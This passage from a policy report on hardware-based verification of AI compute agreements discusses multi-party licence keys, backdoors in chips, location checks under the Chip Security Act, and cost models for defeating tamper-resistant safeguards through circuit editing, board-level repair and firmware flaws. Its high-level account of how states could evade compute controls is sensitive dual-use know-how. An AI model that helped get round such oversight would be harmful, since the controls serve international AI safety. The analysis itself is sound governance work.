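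A larger group gives more protection. With five parties and *k* = 3, the chips keep running if two refuse to sign, and two dishonest parties cannot license a violation. Suppose each party has an independent 5% chance of failing to respond in time. Requiring all five signatures would block 23% of requests, while requiring three would block only 0.12%. Similarly, if each key has a 5% chance of being stolen, a thief has a 0.12% chance of getting the three needed. But governments do not act independently. If three of the five are close allies, they can act together to shut down everyone else's chips.

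The parties could also guarantee a minimum level of service. Petrie and Aarne suggest an irrevocable fallback mode that slows the chips, so a state would keep some computing power whatever the other parties decided. The minimum would have to be low enough that the agreement still constrains the state, but high enough that the guarantee is useful to it. The other parties also could not fix a security flaw in the fallback mode without the owner's cooperation.

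Ansari considers multi-party control of training runs speculative because nobody has built a prototype. Its designers would have to decide who holds the keys, how long a chip waits for an unresponsive party, and what happens when a party leaves. Petrie and Aarne would allow changes to the rules about who can approve later rule changes, so the group could replace a member that leaves. But a large enough majority could use the same power to remove a member that has not left and whose chips still depend on the agreement.

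## Chip makers: hidden flaws and the incentive to build protection

A seal protects a chip only from the day someone fits it. If the chip already contains a hidden flaw, the owner can exploit it without breaking the seal. A flaw in the right place could also let the owner bypass the meters and licence checks inside the chip.

### Flaws planted before the seal goes on

Ansari says a state could plant a backdoor (a hidden way around a chip's protections) in the design, at the foundry that makes the silicon, or at the packaging plant that assembles the pieces into a finished unit. Ansari ranks this threat above attacks on finished chips because one backdoor can affect a whole production run.

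A planted flaw is also harder to notice. An inspector can compare an edited chip with unedited ones, but if every chip has the same flaw, there is no clean chip to compare. Fewer people need to know about a planted flaw, too. A few engineers with access to the design files might be enough to plant it, and Baker and colleagues note that whistleblower programmes depend on how many accomplices a violation has and how loyal they are.

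A state that uses this method has to plan years ahead, before it knows what an agreement will require. If the maker sells the chip widely, any buyer might find the flaw, including the rival state.

The state also needs influence over the maker. If China ran its data centres on Chinese-designed chips, the United States might suspect that Beijing had asked the designer for a meter that undercounts when it receives a secret signal. China could suspect the same of American data centres full of Nvidia chips. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges for any verification that relies on features of the chip.

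A factory could also leave the design alone and, if the monitor is a separate component, divert some of the AI chips before anyone attaches it. Petrie and Aarne point out that this is harder when the monitor is on the same piece of silicon as the AI chip, because the same mask, the template for printing the circuits, then produces both.

### Checking what the factory made

Publishing a design lets both sides search it for flaws before manufacture. Ansari reports that Petrie and colleagues would base their guarantee processor on OpenTitan or Caliptra, two open-source designs for a root of trust. Baker and colleagues want open, heavily vetted designs for secure boot, confidential computing and tamper-proofing on the chip. They treat getting leading chip makers to adopt these designs as a separate problem. Makers are unlikely to publish the rest of the chip, which could also contain hidden flaws.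 Even in a published design, reviewers can miss a subtle flaw, and reviewing the design does not show that the factory followed it.

To check that a chip matches its declared design, a laboratory can photograph it layer by layer and compare the images with the design. Baker and colleagues list this comparison as an open research problem. The declared design is code in a hardware description language, which specifies what the circuits should do, while the images show where the wires and transistors are. Many layouts can implement the same code, so a difference in layout does not prove tampering. A change to the material that does not alter any shapes might not appear in the images. The comparison would also miss a flaw that was already in the declared design, because the chip would match that design.

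Photographing the layers destroys the chip, so inspectors can examine only a random sample. If every chip has the flaw, one chip is enough, provided the laboratory can recognise the flaw. Sample size matters mainly when the maker has put the flaw in only some chips, such as those for one customer. By the formula used earlier for seals, inspectors would need to destroy 29 chips for a 95% chance of finding a flaw present in 10% of chips, assuming the laboratory never misses it. At $30,000 each, those chips would cost $870,000. For a flaw in 1% of chips, inspectors would need to destroy 299, which would cost about $9 million, or 0.3% of the value of a 100,000-chip fleet. Both figures exclude the laboratory work. Inspectors should take the sample from chips installed in the data centre, because a maker who supplied the samples could send clean ones.

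Another approach is to monitor the chips from outside with devices that both sides have vetted. Baker and colleagues describe two kinds. A network tap intercepts the data that chips exchange and checks it against the declared workload. An analog sensor, such as a power meter, helps estimate how much computing a site has done. Developers could fit some versions to existing AI chips and design them mainly for security. A prover with a flawed chip would also have to deceive an instrument that its chip supplier did not build.

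However, a tap cannot detect work that stays inside one server, and a power meter does not directly record what the chips computed. The verifier would re-run parts of the declared work on a small trusted cluster to check it against the sensor readings, but the prover might design code or data to pass that test. Baker and colleagues expect provers to be able to get around both built-in features and outside devices until research has progressed substantially. The monitoring devices also have their own supply chain, although a simple device with one purpose should be easier to examine than an AI chip.

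### The fear of a backdoor for the verifier

The prover worries instead that the safeguard contains a backdoor for the verifier. A guarantee processor needs access to data about the chip's workload and some control over how the chip is used. If it had a secret channel to the verifier, a rival state could steal models or shut down a data centre in a crisis. Petrie and Aarne therefore want the system to contain no hidden means of surveillance or control and no intentional security flaws. They also want third parties to be able to confirm that it works as expected.

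The same checks address both fears, since an undeclared circuit could serve either side. But they also give a dishonest prover a legitimate reason to study the safeguard. A state that photographs a chip to look for backdoors may find a weakness that it can use against the whole fleet. The design would therefore have to stay secure even if opponents knew everything about it except the keys.

This fear has already affected the chip trade. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, an AI chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market under US export rules. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes its public position as "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware."

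Nvidia has a commercial reason to take this position, because foreign customers may stop buying chips that another government could switch off. The position seems to rule out expiring licences, even if several governments had to approve each one. It is more compatible with a meter or location check that the owner knows about. A government that doubts Nvidia's denial faces the same problem as a treaty verifier, which must trust the maker or find its own way to examine the chips.

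Distrust of foreign chips may also encourage states to make their own. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model in which overly strict export controls speed up a rival's innovation, and warns that hardware-based governance depends on a few companies continuing to dominate advanced chip making. If China relied on its own chips, it would have less reason to fear an American backdoor, but the United States would have more reason to fear a hidden flaw. Chinese companies would also have to build the safeguards.

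### Firmware, retrofits and integrated hardware

Petrie and Aarne compare several ways of adding safeguards to AI chips, three of which involve firmware or hardware.

| Route | Who has to cooperate | Speed | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware update | The chip maker, which signs the firmware | Fastest of the three | Relies on the chip's existing security; hard to audit on a proprietary chip |
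| Retrofitted monitor | A third party may be able to build it, with the data centre's help | Faster than a new chip | Easier to separate from the AI chip; needs extra supply-chain security |
| Integrated hardware | The chip maker, for each type of chip | 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips at the frontier | Cannot be added to existing chips |

A firmware update could make existing chips require occasional authorisation from the manufacturer or a regulator. Secure boot accepts only firmware that the maker has signed, so even a treaty body with its own programmers would need the maker's help to install it. A hardware retrofit depends less on the maker. Petrie and Aarne suggest plugging a monitor into a spare drive slot (each tray in Nvidia's NVL72 has eight) or replacing the network interface with one that also does the monitoring. Retrofits may be especially useful for countries that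 cannot buy Nvidia's newest chips.

The estimate for integrated hardware is the sum of two delays. Petrie and Aarne guess that adding the changes to all leading chip designs would take one to four years. They use data from the research institute Epoch AI to estimate that older chips would remain useful for frontier development for 2.7 to 3.9 years after the new generation's launch. This second delay would be longer if the stock of computing power grew more slowly, because new chips would take longer to outnumber the old ones.

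Ansari cites a similar estimate from the CNAS report on secure chips, which allows 18 months to four years for development and four more years for widespread deployment, or 5.5 to eight years in total. Onni Aarne worked on both estimates, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. By Petrie and Aarne's estimate, a manufacturer that started in January 2027 would finish between autumn 2030 and late 2034. Petrie and Aarne wanted safeguards ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies plan to build before 2030. Only firmware and retrofits now seem fast enough for most of those data centres.

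The rough limits on added cost given earlier were 1% to 2% typically and 20% with high-level support. Petrie and Aarne also give a middle limit of 5% where regulation requires the safeguards. On a $30,000 chip, 1% to 2% is $300 to $600, 5% is $1,500 and 20% is $6,000. For 100,000 chips, the totals are $30 million to $60 million, $150 million and $600 million.

Chip makers have little reason to pay for these safeguards voluntarily, because the safeguards would constrain their customers and a maker who added them alone might lose sales to competitors. A law that applied to every maker would reduce this disadvantage. Access to more markets might also be an incentive. Baker and colleagues argue that governments could replace some country-wide export bans with checks on how buyers use the chips, which could bring chip makers more revenue.

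### What the Chip Security Act would require

The United States may soon require chip companies to provide limited protection. The Chip Security Act is a bill to stop the smuggling of AI chips to countries barred from buying them, above all China. A House committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026, according to the bill tracker wtfvote.us (*Chip Security Act*). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, notes that its supporters then sought to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

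The Chip Security Act appears close to passing. On 8 December 2026 the House and Senate each released a version of the defence bill, though the two still differed, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026). The Act is one of three export-control bills in the House version, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. It was not yet law, but Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the House could vote within days.

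In June, Representative Bill Huizenga, the Act's sponsor, proposed detailed wording in the US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). Negotiators may have changed it since; they reportedly softened another of the three bills. Huizenga's text would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported data-centre chips, so that officials could reliably tell whether someone had illegally diverted them. The mechanism need not be part of the chip. It could be a periodic inspection of the buyer's site, a trusted company's statement that it can account for all the chips, a location check by software or firmware, or another method that the department finds convincing.

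This version would not require chips to resist tampering. The department could make companies report evidence of tampering, including attempts to disable or spoof the mechanism. Within two years, the department would have to study ways to prevent tampering, how vulnerable those methods are, and the cost of defeating them at scale. It could then require stronger mechanisms, up to two years after finishing the study. If the Act became law in January 2027, a requirement based on the first study might not arrive until January 2031.

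The text also says that nothing in it directs the department to require a kill switch, or a location check that needs physical changes to the hardware. CAIS Action Fund, which supports the Act, says the Act "explicitly forbids" backdoors, kill switches and spyware. That overstates the clause, because not directing officials to require something does not ban it. Still, the clause makes the Act unlikely to lead to self-disabling chips.

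The Act would help compute verification only a little. It covers where chips are, but not how much work they do or for what purpose. It would not apply to chips in the United States, so it would give China no assurance about American data centres. But it could lay useful groundwork, because the department would have the power to record each exported chip's location and user. The department would also have to consider recommending looser export rules for chips with security mechanisms, which would give makers a reason to build them.

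Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, criticises the version that the House committee approved because it allows "periodic" inspections rather than random ones and sets long deadlines. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection about inspections is sound. Huizenga's text has the same wording, and a buyer who knew the date of an inspection could bring diverted chips back before it took place.

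### Whether location checks would work

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the Act, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia had been more positive in private. He said its representatives answered technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays the interview.

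Foster supports the bill and is describing conversations that left no written record. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. But other evidence suggests that a basic location check is feasible. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, mentions demonstrations on Nvidia H100s, and in December 2025 Nvidia announced a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could show which country the chips are in. The industry association may still be right that the requirements are untested, because a demonstration with a willing owner does not show what happens when the owner tries to cheat.

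The software for such checks seems cheap. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the US think tank IAPS, estimates that a scheme that times chips' replies would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Spread over 100,000 chips, that is less than $10 each, or about 0.03% of the price of an H100. Satellite positioning is a poor alternative because the signals are too weak to get through data-centre walls and are easy to fake, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

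*Tracking AI Chips*, by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, is more cautious. Published in September 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), it finds that governments could introduce location verification at a "feasible but non-trivial cost". Location verification would give investigators leads and impose costs on smugglers, but the researchers think its serious shortcomings limit its value and have received too little attention. Their preferred system combines timed replies with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. This may partly explain why they sound less optimistic about cost than IAPS, since inspections require staff and travel, and more suspicious results would mean more inspections.

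IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* also warns that timed replies reveal little about chips that are in transit or in a warehouse and not yet switched on. Remote video inspections could help, but a dishonest owner might stage them or use AI to fake the footage. CSET likewise considers timed replies more robust than video.

CSET recommends letting companies try different methods at first, after which the Commerce Department could require the best one. A single body should know where each chip is meant to be, even after it has changed owners several times, and a certified third party should run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest. In a treaty, both states would have to trust that third party, because whoever ran the servers could report a false location or ignore a suspicious reply.

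A copied key would fool even a well-run system. A smuggler may be unable to extract a key, but a state with a chip laboratory might be able to. Location checks in software could therefore work reasonably well against smugglers and still fail against a state. Foster plans to propose a stricter law that would require a licence to operate advanced AI chips and check that licence before a chip could connect. This would partly move enforcement onto the chip, but it would also revive the argument over kill switches.

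## What subversion costs

The cost of defeating a safeguard that stops smugglers largely determines whether it would also stop a state. The attacker pays a fixed cost once to find a method that works, then a marginal cost for each chip.

### The attacker's bill

Suppose an attacker wants *k* chips working without their safeguards. Finding a method costs *F*, and each attempt on a chip then costs *m* in labour and machine time. A share *y* of attempts succeed, and each failure ruins a chip that costs *P* to replace. On average the attacker needs *k*/*y* attempts, of which *k*(1 − *y*)/*y* fail, so the total cost is

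*F* + *k m*/*y* + *k P*(1 − *y*)/*y*

This leaves out the price of the *k* chips that end up working, since the attacker already owns them.

The table shows an illustrative case, with *F* = $200 million, *k* = 10,000, *m* = $5,000 and *P* = $30,000. These are round numbers, not estimates for any real chip.

| Success rate (*y*) | Chips ruined | Cost of the work | Cost of replacement chips | Total, including *F* |
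|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1,111 | $56 million | $33 million | $289 million |
| 0.5 | 10,000 | $100 million | $300 million | $600 million |
| 0.1 | 90,000 | $500 million | $2.7 billion | $3.4 billion |

At a success rate of 0.5, a design that destroys the chip when tampering fails doubles the attacker's total cost from $300 million to $600 million, because the attacker has to replace ruined chips instead of trying again on the same ones. At a success rate of 0.9, it adds only 13%, so self-destruction helps most against attacks that are already unreliable.

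Replacing chips may also cost more than the list price, especially for a state under export controls. TechSpot's *China sees surge in Nvidia AI chip repair businesses despite export bans* gives black-market prices of $45,000 to $53,000 for an H100 in China. At $50,000 a chip, the total at a success rate of 0.5 would be $800 million. An attacker that cannot buy replacements is limited to the chips it already has, and at a success rate of 0.1 it would need 100,000 chips to end up with 10,000.

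An attack that spreads by software ruins no chips and costs almost nothing to repeat, so the total stays close to $200 million however many chips the attacker unlocks. That is $20,000 per chip for 10,000 chips and $200 per chip for a million. The physical attack with a success rate of 0.5 would cost another $40,000 for every working chip, however many the attacker had already unlocked. Making physical tampering more expensive therefore adds little protection while the firmware has a flaw that is cheaper to exploit.

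### Prices for editing a chip

Chip makers routinely pay laboratories to cut and reconnect a chip's wiring with a focused ion beam, so some prices are public. Utah Nanofab, a shared laboratory at the University of Utah, charges companies $144 an hour for an ion-beam machine (*Electron Microscopy & Surface Analysis Lab Rates*, 2025) and another $144 an hour for professional staff (*Industry User Rates*). At $288 an hour for both, the $5,000 in the example would buy about 17 hours per attempt.

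At a success rate of 0.9, the attacker would need about 190,000 machine hours. If each machine ran for 6,000 hours a year, 32 machines could finish the work in a year. The trade magazine Power Systems Design puts the price of one machine at about $1 million, so 32 might cost $32 million. The attacker would also need about 100 full-time operators. The Utah machine is a general-purpose tool, and one suited to the newest chips probably costs more, but the expense is well within the means of a large state.

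The cost is much higher if the attacker has to make thousands of edits per chip. At the Utah rates, the 69 days of editing estimated earlier for a chip with 10,000 security blocks would cost $480,000, or 16 times the price of the chip. Doing this to 10,000 chips would cost $4.8 billion and occupy nearly 2,800 machines for a year, even if every edit succeeded.

Not every edit would succeed. Akerson (2023) warns in *Fundamentals of Circuit Edit*, a primer from the toolmaker Thermo Fisher Scientific, that even expert operators sometimes fail and that the skill takes time and practice to learn. Engineers mostly edit prototypes and pre-production parts, but once a fix works on a prototype, they can copy it onto more devices for test teams and even customers (Thermo Fisher Scientific, *Semiconductor Advancement and Time-To-Market Enhanced with New Circuit Edit Solution*). Edits are therefore repeatable,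 but editing 10,000 chips would take far more repetitions than supplying a test team.

Better tools can also raise the success rate sharply. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* relies on most common editing tools being too coarse for advanced chips, but Thermo Fisher Scientific already sells a circuit-editing system for chips made with processes below 7 nanometres. The company's *Growing need for semiconductor nanoprobing* reports that a newer technique for locating faults in the most advanced chips raised the success rate from under 5% to over 90%. That is a seller's figure, and it is for finding defects, not altering circuits. But if editing improved as much, the total in the example would fall from $6.9 billion to $289 million.

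### The repair trade in China

An attacker who can defeat a safeguard by working on the circuit board, without touching the silicon, might pay much less. Repair prices for banned Nvidia chips in China give some idea of the cost. According to BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), a Reuters report, about a dozen small companies offered such repairs in July 2025. One repaired up to 500 AI chips a month for $1,400 to $2,800 each. Another could repair up to 200 a month and charged about 10% of the chip's original price.

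The larger company had repaired gaming cards for 15 years but started on AI chips only in late 2024, and in well under a year it was repairing 500 a month. It has a room for up to 256 servers where it can test its work. At its prices, 10,000 repairs would cost $14 million to $28 million. The company would need 20 months to do them alone, and five companies of its size would need four months.

Repair is a limited comparison for tampering because nothing in the chips resists the companies as they test software, diagnose faults in boards and memory, and replace broken parts. A paired component or a sensor that ruins the chip would make this work slower and riskier. The owners also have an unusually strong reason to pay, because smuggled chips are scarce and have no warranty, as Tom's Hardware's *Underground China repair shops thrive servicing illicit Nvidia GPUs* points out. Still, designers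 should not count on board-level work costing more than a few thousand dollars per chip.

### Time, staff and redesign

The formula also leaves out several drawbacks that may matter more to a state than money, including delay. If the attacker alters 500 chips a month, the last of 10,000 will be ready after 20 months, and the average chip will have sat idle for about ten. With a working life of three years, that wastes 28% of the chips' useful time, worth about $83 million at $30,000 per chip. The loss is greater if a training run needs all 10,000 at once, because the chips altered first then sit idle until the last ones are ready.

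Secrecy limits how many people an attacker can use. Petrie and Aarne expect a company to involve only a few trusted employees, because any of them might become a whistleblower. They compare this with the Volkswagen scandal, in which dozens of employees helped rig cars to pass emissions tests. A state working in secret might use hundreds of specialists, and one that had openly broken a treaty might use thousands.

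If each person has an independent 1% chance of exposing the project in a year, the chance that at least one does so is 26% with 30 people and 95% with 300. A state can vet its staff and punish leaks, so 1% may be too high, but the risk still grows quickly with the size of the team. Salaries are a smaller obstacle. At the Utah rate for professional staff, 300 people working 2,000 hours a year would cost about $86 million annually, so the $200 million fixed cost in the example would pay for a little over two years of their work.

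Chips ruined during tampering add to the attacker's costs and are another threat to secrecy. If 5% of chips fail in an ordinary year, a fleet of 100,000 loses 5,000. To tamper successfully with 10,000 chips, an attacker with a success rate of 0.9 would ruin another 1,111, and the total might look like the losses of a bad year. With a success rate of 0.5, the attacker would ruin another 10,000 and triple the fleet's losses.

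Attackers may also have to start again when the chips change. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that owners may move to a new generation every two years, and if each generation fixes the last one's flaws, a fixed cost of $200 million becomes $100 million a year. Varying the design within a generation also raises the attacker's costs. If the fleet had four designs, the attacker would have to pay for four methods or settle for a quarter of the chips. Later methods would probably be cheaper than the first, though, because the attacker keeps its tools and trained staff.

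### Past contests over locked hardware

Like compute verification, Nvidia's attempt to stop people from mining cryptocurrency on its graphics cards restricted what owners could do with chips they had bought. Nvidia introduced the limiter in February 2021 (Tom's Hardware, *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB*), but soon undid it by accidentally publishing the wrong driver (PC Gamer, *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked*). Mining software recovered 70% of the cards' full mining speed by August 2021, and the mining company NiceHash restored all of it in May 2022 (TechPowerUp, *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards*).

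The limiter lasted about 15 months, and once NiceHash had broken it, other owners only had to install a program. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry* tested the program on one card and measured a rise from 77 million to about 108 million calculations a second. The program worked on almost every affected card. At first it didn't unlock two models with a newer limiter, but NiceHash soon recovered 90% of their speed.

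This is a poor guide to how long a hardened AI chip would last, because the limiter had no secure enclosure and nobody inspected the cards. Its most useful lesson is about updates, since Tom's Hardware observed that miners could keep their existing drivers whatever Nvidia did next. Expiring licences on AI chips could prevent this if the authoriser renewed them only for chips with current firmware.

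The smartcards that protected pay television resisted attack poorly. Anderson and Kuhn wrote in their 1996 paper *Tamper Resistance* that "smartcards are broken routinely". Even a processor that a government signals agency had called the most secure generally available turned out to be vulnerable. Some breaks can be extended cheaply to other devices. Anderson's later textbook chapter, also called *Tamper Resistance*, gives the example of remote car keys, where reverse-engineering one device led to attacks on the whole class.

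Smartcards are small, low-power chips, cheap enough that an attacker can ruin hundreds of them for less than the price of one AI chip, which makes *P* close to zero in the formula. AI chips are much more expensive to practise on, and an enclosure around one has room for sensors and a battery. But a state with thousands of AI chips can afford to ruin some of them, and if every chip shared the same secret, extracting it from one would compromise them all, as it would with car keys.

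Microsoft's Xbox One is the best result for the defenders. Chen (2019), in *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*, said that people had modified every earlier games console to run pirated games, while the Xbox One and Sony's PlayStation 4 had gone nearly six years without being modified this way. Microsoft expected owners to attack the hardware, so it developed a custom chip with AMD and treated everything the chip read from storage or memory as untrustworthy.

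*Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (Schneier, 2026) reports that a researcher broke the console's security more than a decade after its release. The flaw is in the silicon, so Microsoft cannot fix it with an update. But according to TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked*, the attack works only on the original model and requires difficult hardware changes to each console.

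O'Gara and colleagues assume that an AI chip has a working life of three years, so a design that held out for twelve, as this one did, might outlast the chips it protects. But a state could spend far more than one researcher did, and would have good reason to keep a success secret. Having to modify each machine is also less of an obstacle in a data centre. Consoles are scattered across millions of homes and most of their owners lack the skill, whereas a state could train one team to make the same change thousands of times in one building.

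### Whether chip-by-chip attacks scale

Ansari thinks attacking chips one by one is uneconomic even for states. This seems to conflict with Petrie and Aarne's uncertainty about the cost of defeating each additional enclosure. Petrie and Aarne also expect that a state openly breaching a treaty could set up a systematic process for disabling the safeguards on many chips.

The disagreement is partly about different attacks. Ansari means work on the silicon itself, and the Utah prices support that view for a design with thousands of separate locks, but not for a chip with one vulnerable meter. A state could edit 10,000 chips of that second kind in a year with a few dozen machines. The earlier figure of ten laboratories editing one chip a day was a limit on a small programme, and a large state could buy more machines and train more operators.

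For enclosures, the evidence is too thin to support optimism or pessimism. If the success rate is 0.9 and the other values stay as in the example, unlocking 10,000 chips costs $239 million at $500 per attempt and $789 million at $50,000 per attempt. For 100,000 chips, the totals are $589 million and $6.1 billion. The uncertainty therefore matters most for the largest violations, which an agreement most needs to prevent.

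Once an attacker gets through an enclosure, the remaining work may resemble ordinary board repair. The cost of subverting each additional chip could then be quite low, unless the chip has its own defences or the enclosure destroys it first. The claim that attacks do not scale is plausible for some AI chip designs but would have to be tested for the rest, so negotiators should not treat it as a general fact.

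### What a paid attack would measure

A government could pay a skilled red team to attack a safeguard and record what the team spends. Smartcard evaluators already do something similar. *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2025), from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, rates an attack by the time, expertise, inside knowledge, samples and equipment it needs. The Joint Interpretation Library's 2024 document of the same title scores discovering an attack separately from repeating it, then adds the two scores.

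For compute verification, it would be better to keep the scores for finding an attack and repeating it separate. An attack that is hard to find and easy to repeat could get the same total as one that is easy to find and hard to repeat, but only the second becomes much more expensive when the attacker needs 100,000 chips. A red team should therefore report everything it spent before its first success, as an estimate of *F*. It should then attack a fresh batch of chips with the finished method to estimate *m* and *y*, and record whether the unlocked chips run at full speed and for how long.

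The batch has to be fairly large. If the team unlocks 10 chips out of 20, the true success rate could plausibly be from 27% to 73%, and the total in the example could be from $380 million to $1.2 billion. If it unlocks 50 out of 100, the total could be from $480 million to $775 million. A hundred chips would cost $3 million, which is small compared with the cost of designing a safeguard around a wrong estimate. The team could then mix its altered chips with untouched ones and give them to inspectors, to measure how often the inspectors recognise tampering and how often they raise a false alarm.

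If a paid team defeats an enclosure, the amount it spent is a rough upper limit on the fixed cost of subversion, since a state could presumably do the same for a similar sum. A failure is harder to interpret, because a state with $200 million might still defeat an enclosure that a team with $10 million did not. That is a reason to pay for several teams with different skills, and to give them the design documents a state might steal. The rewards chip companies usually offer for finding hardware flaws are far too small to attract an effort on this scale.

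### Whether AI lowers the fixed cost

AI seems likely to make some attacks cheaper to find. O'Gara and colleagues report that newer methods of inferring secrets from a chip's power use and emissions rely on machine learning to defeat established defences. Ansari cites research in which automated tools rediscovered flaws in the protected areas of small embedded processors. People had previously found these flaws only by hand. Those processors are much simpler than AI chips, and neither source estimates the savings.

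Any savings would reduce the cost of software attacks by the largest proportion. Halving *F* in the example would halve the cost of an attack that spreads by software, from $200 million to $100 million. A physical attack with a success rate of 0.5 would fall only from $600 million to $500 million, because the attacker would still have to work on 20,000 chips and ruin half of them. AI could reduce this per-chip cost too if it helped operators choose safer edits.

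Designers can use the same tools to find flaws before manufacture, but they can't fix flaws in the circuits or boot ROM once the chip is made. Attackers can keep looking for those flaws with better tools throughout the chip's life. If *F* halved every year, a method that cost $200 million when the chip went on sale would cost $25 million three years later. A safeguard therefore has to be strong enough for the chip's last year in service, when attacking it will be cheapest.

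## What evading an agreement is worth

The $600 million attack in the earlier example makes sense only if 10,000 unlocked chips are worth more than that to the attacker. Evading an agreement could bring extra computing power, a commercial lead over companies that comply, or a military or strategic advantage over another state.

EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that customers were paying $2.74 an hour to rent an H100 in mid-October, while the median advertised price was $3.53. This rental value counts as a gain from evading an agreement only if the agreement would have left the chips idle. If the owner could have legally rented them out, using them for a forbidden run means giving up that rent, which is part of the cost of the violation.

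A commercial lead is harder to price, though a company could make a rough estimate. If a forbidden model brought in an extra $200 million of profit a month and stayed ahead for 15 months, the lead would be worth $3 billion. The company would have to sell the model while hiding how it was trained. A model far better than its legal competitors would attract suspicion, but the company could attribute the gap to better algorithms, and outsiders would find that hard to disprove.

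Nobody can reliably estimate what a strategic advantage is worth in money, because nobody buys or sells it and its value depends on what a government fears from its rival as well as what it hopes to gain. Strategic advantage is still probably the main reason a state would cheat, because a state that wanted only money could rent out its chips at much less risk.

### How large a violation has to be

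The number of chips a training run needs is the number of operations in the run divided by the number one chip can do in the time available. If an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million chip-hours, which is 32,000 chips for 90 days or 8,000 for a year. Epoch AI estimates that the world had the equivalent of about 16 million H100s in operation at the end of 2025, so 32,000 would be 0.2% of the total.

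Better training methods shrink this number. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts many tests of AI models on a single scale to compare models from different years. It estimates that the computing needed for a given result falls roughly sixfold a year.

| Training run | Chips for 90 days | Cost at $2.74 an hour | Cost at $3.53 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ operations | 32,000 | $190 million | $245 million |
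| The same result a year later | 5,400 | $32 million | $41 million |
| The same result two years later | 890 | $5 million | $7 million |

These prices exclude staff, experiments and failed runs. The sixfold rate is also uncertain. At a threefold rate, the same result would still need about 10,700 chips after a year. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) points out that many new methods help large runs much more than small ones, so a state that shrank its run might lose part of the gain. Some of the best methods may also be company secrets.

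Figures from Anthropic suggest that a violation could already be fairly small. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Anthropic used under 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that set new performance records. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that some took considerably less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish warned that a regulatory threshold of 10²⁶ could miss capable models, and Anthropic now proposes 10²⁵. A run of 10²⁵ operations would take about 3,200 chips for 90 days and cost $19 million at the lower rental price.

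*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, called this "really bad news" for agreements that rely on compute verification. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that it depends on how much computing the dangerous capabilities need. Anthropic said "most", so its strongest models may have used more. Nesov reckons that if Fable 5.0, one of those models, took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, reproducing it with newer methods might still take 10²⁶. These guesses suggest that 32,000 chips is a reasonable figure for a violation that involves training a model near today's frontier, but too high for one that involves a weaker model.

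Small violations do not necessarily make verification hopeless. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues deliberately assume that algorithms will improve quickly and that developers can spread training across many small data centres. They still expect that states could verify rules on data-centre computing after about five years of serious effort, though not today.

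As training methods improve, a state that wants a fixed capability, such as help with designing a weapon, needs fewer chips every year. But compliant developers can use the better methods too. A state that wants to stay ahead of rivals who train up to a fixed cap therefore still has to exceed the cap by some multiple, and the number of chips needed for that does not fall.

### What buyers pay to get round export controls

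Chip smuggling is some evidence of what people will pay to evade controls. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). Huang and Nvidia had long denied this, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). His admission is fairly strong evidence that smuggling occurs because it was against Nvidia's interest.

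Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer of Nvidia. Huang learned in 2024 that the US government was investigating whether Megaspeed was diverting chips to China. Nvidia later found that Megaspeed did not want it to look into some of the chips in its data centres, and stopped selling to the company in June 2025. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed, and the Justice Department was still investigating, according to AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). The 18 months between Nvidia's decision and the hearing were long enough for six consecutive 90-day training runs.

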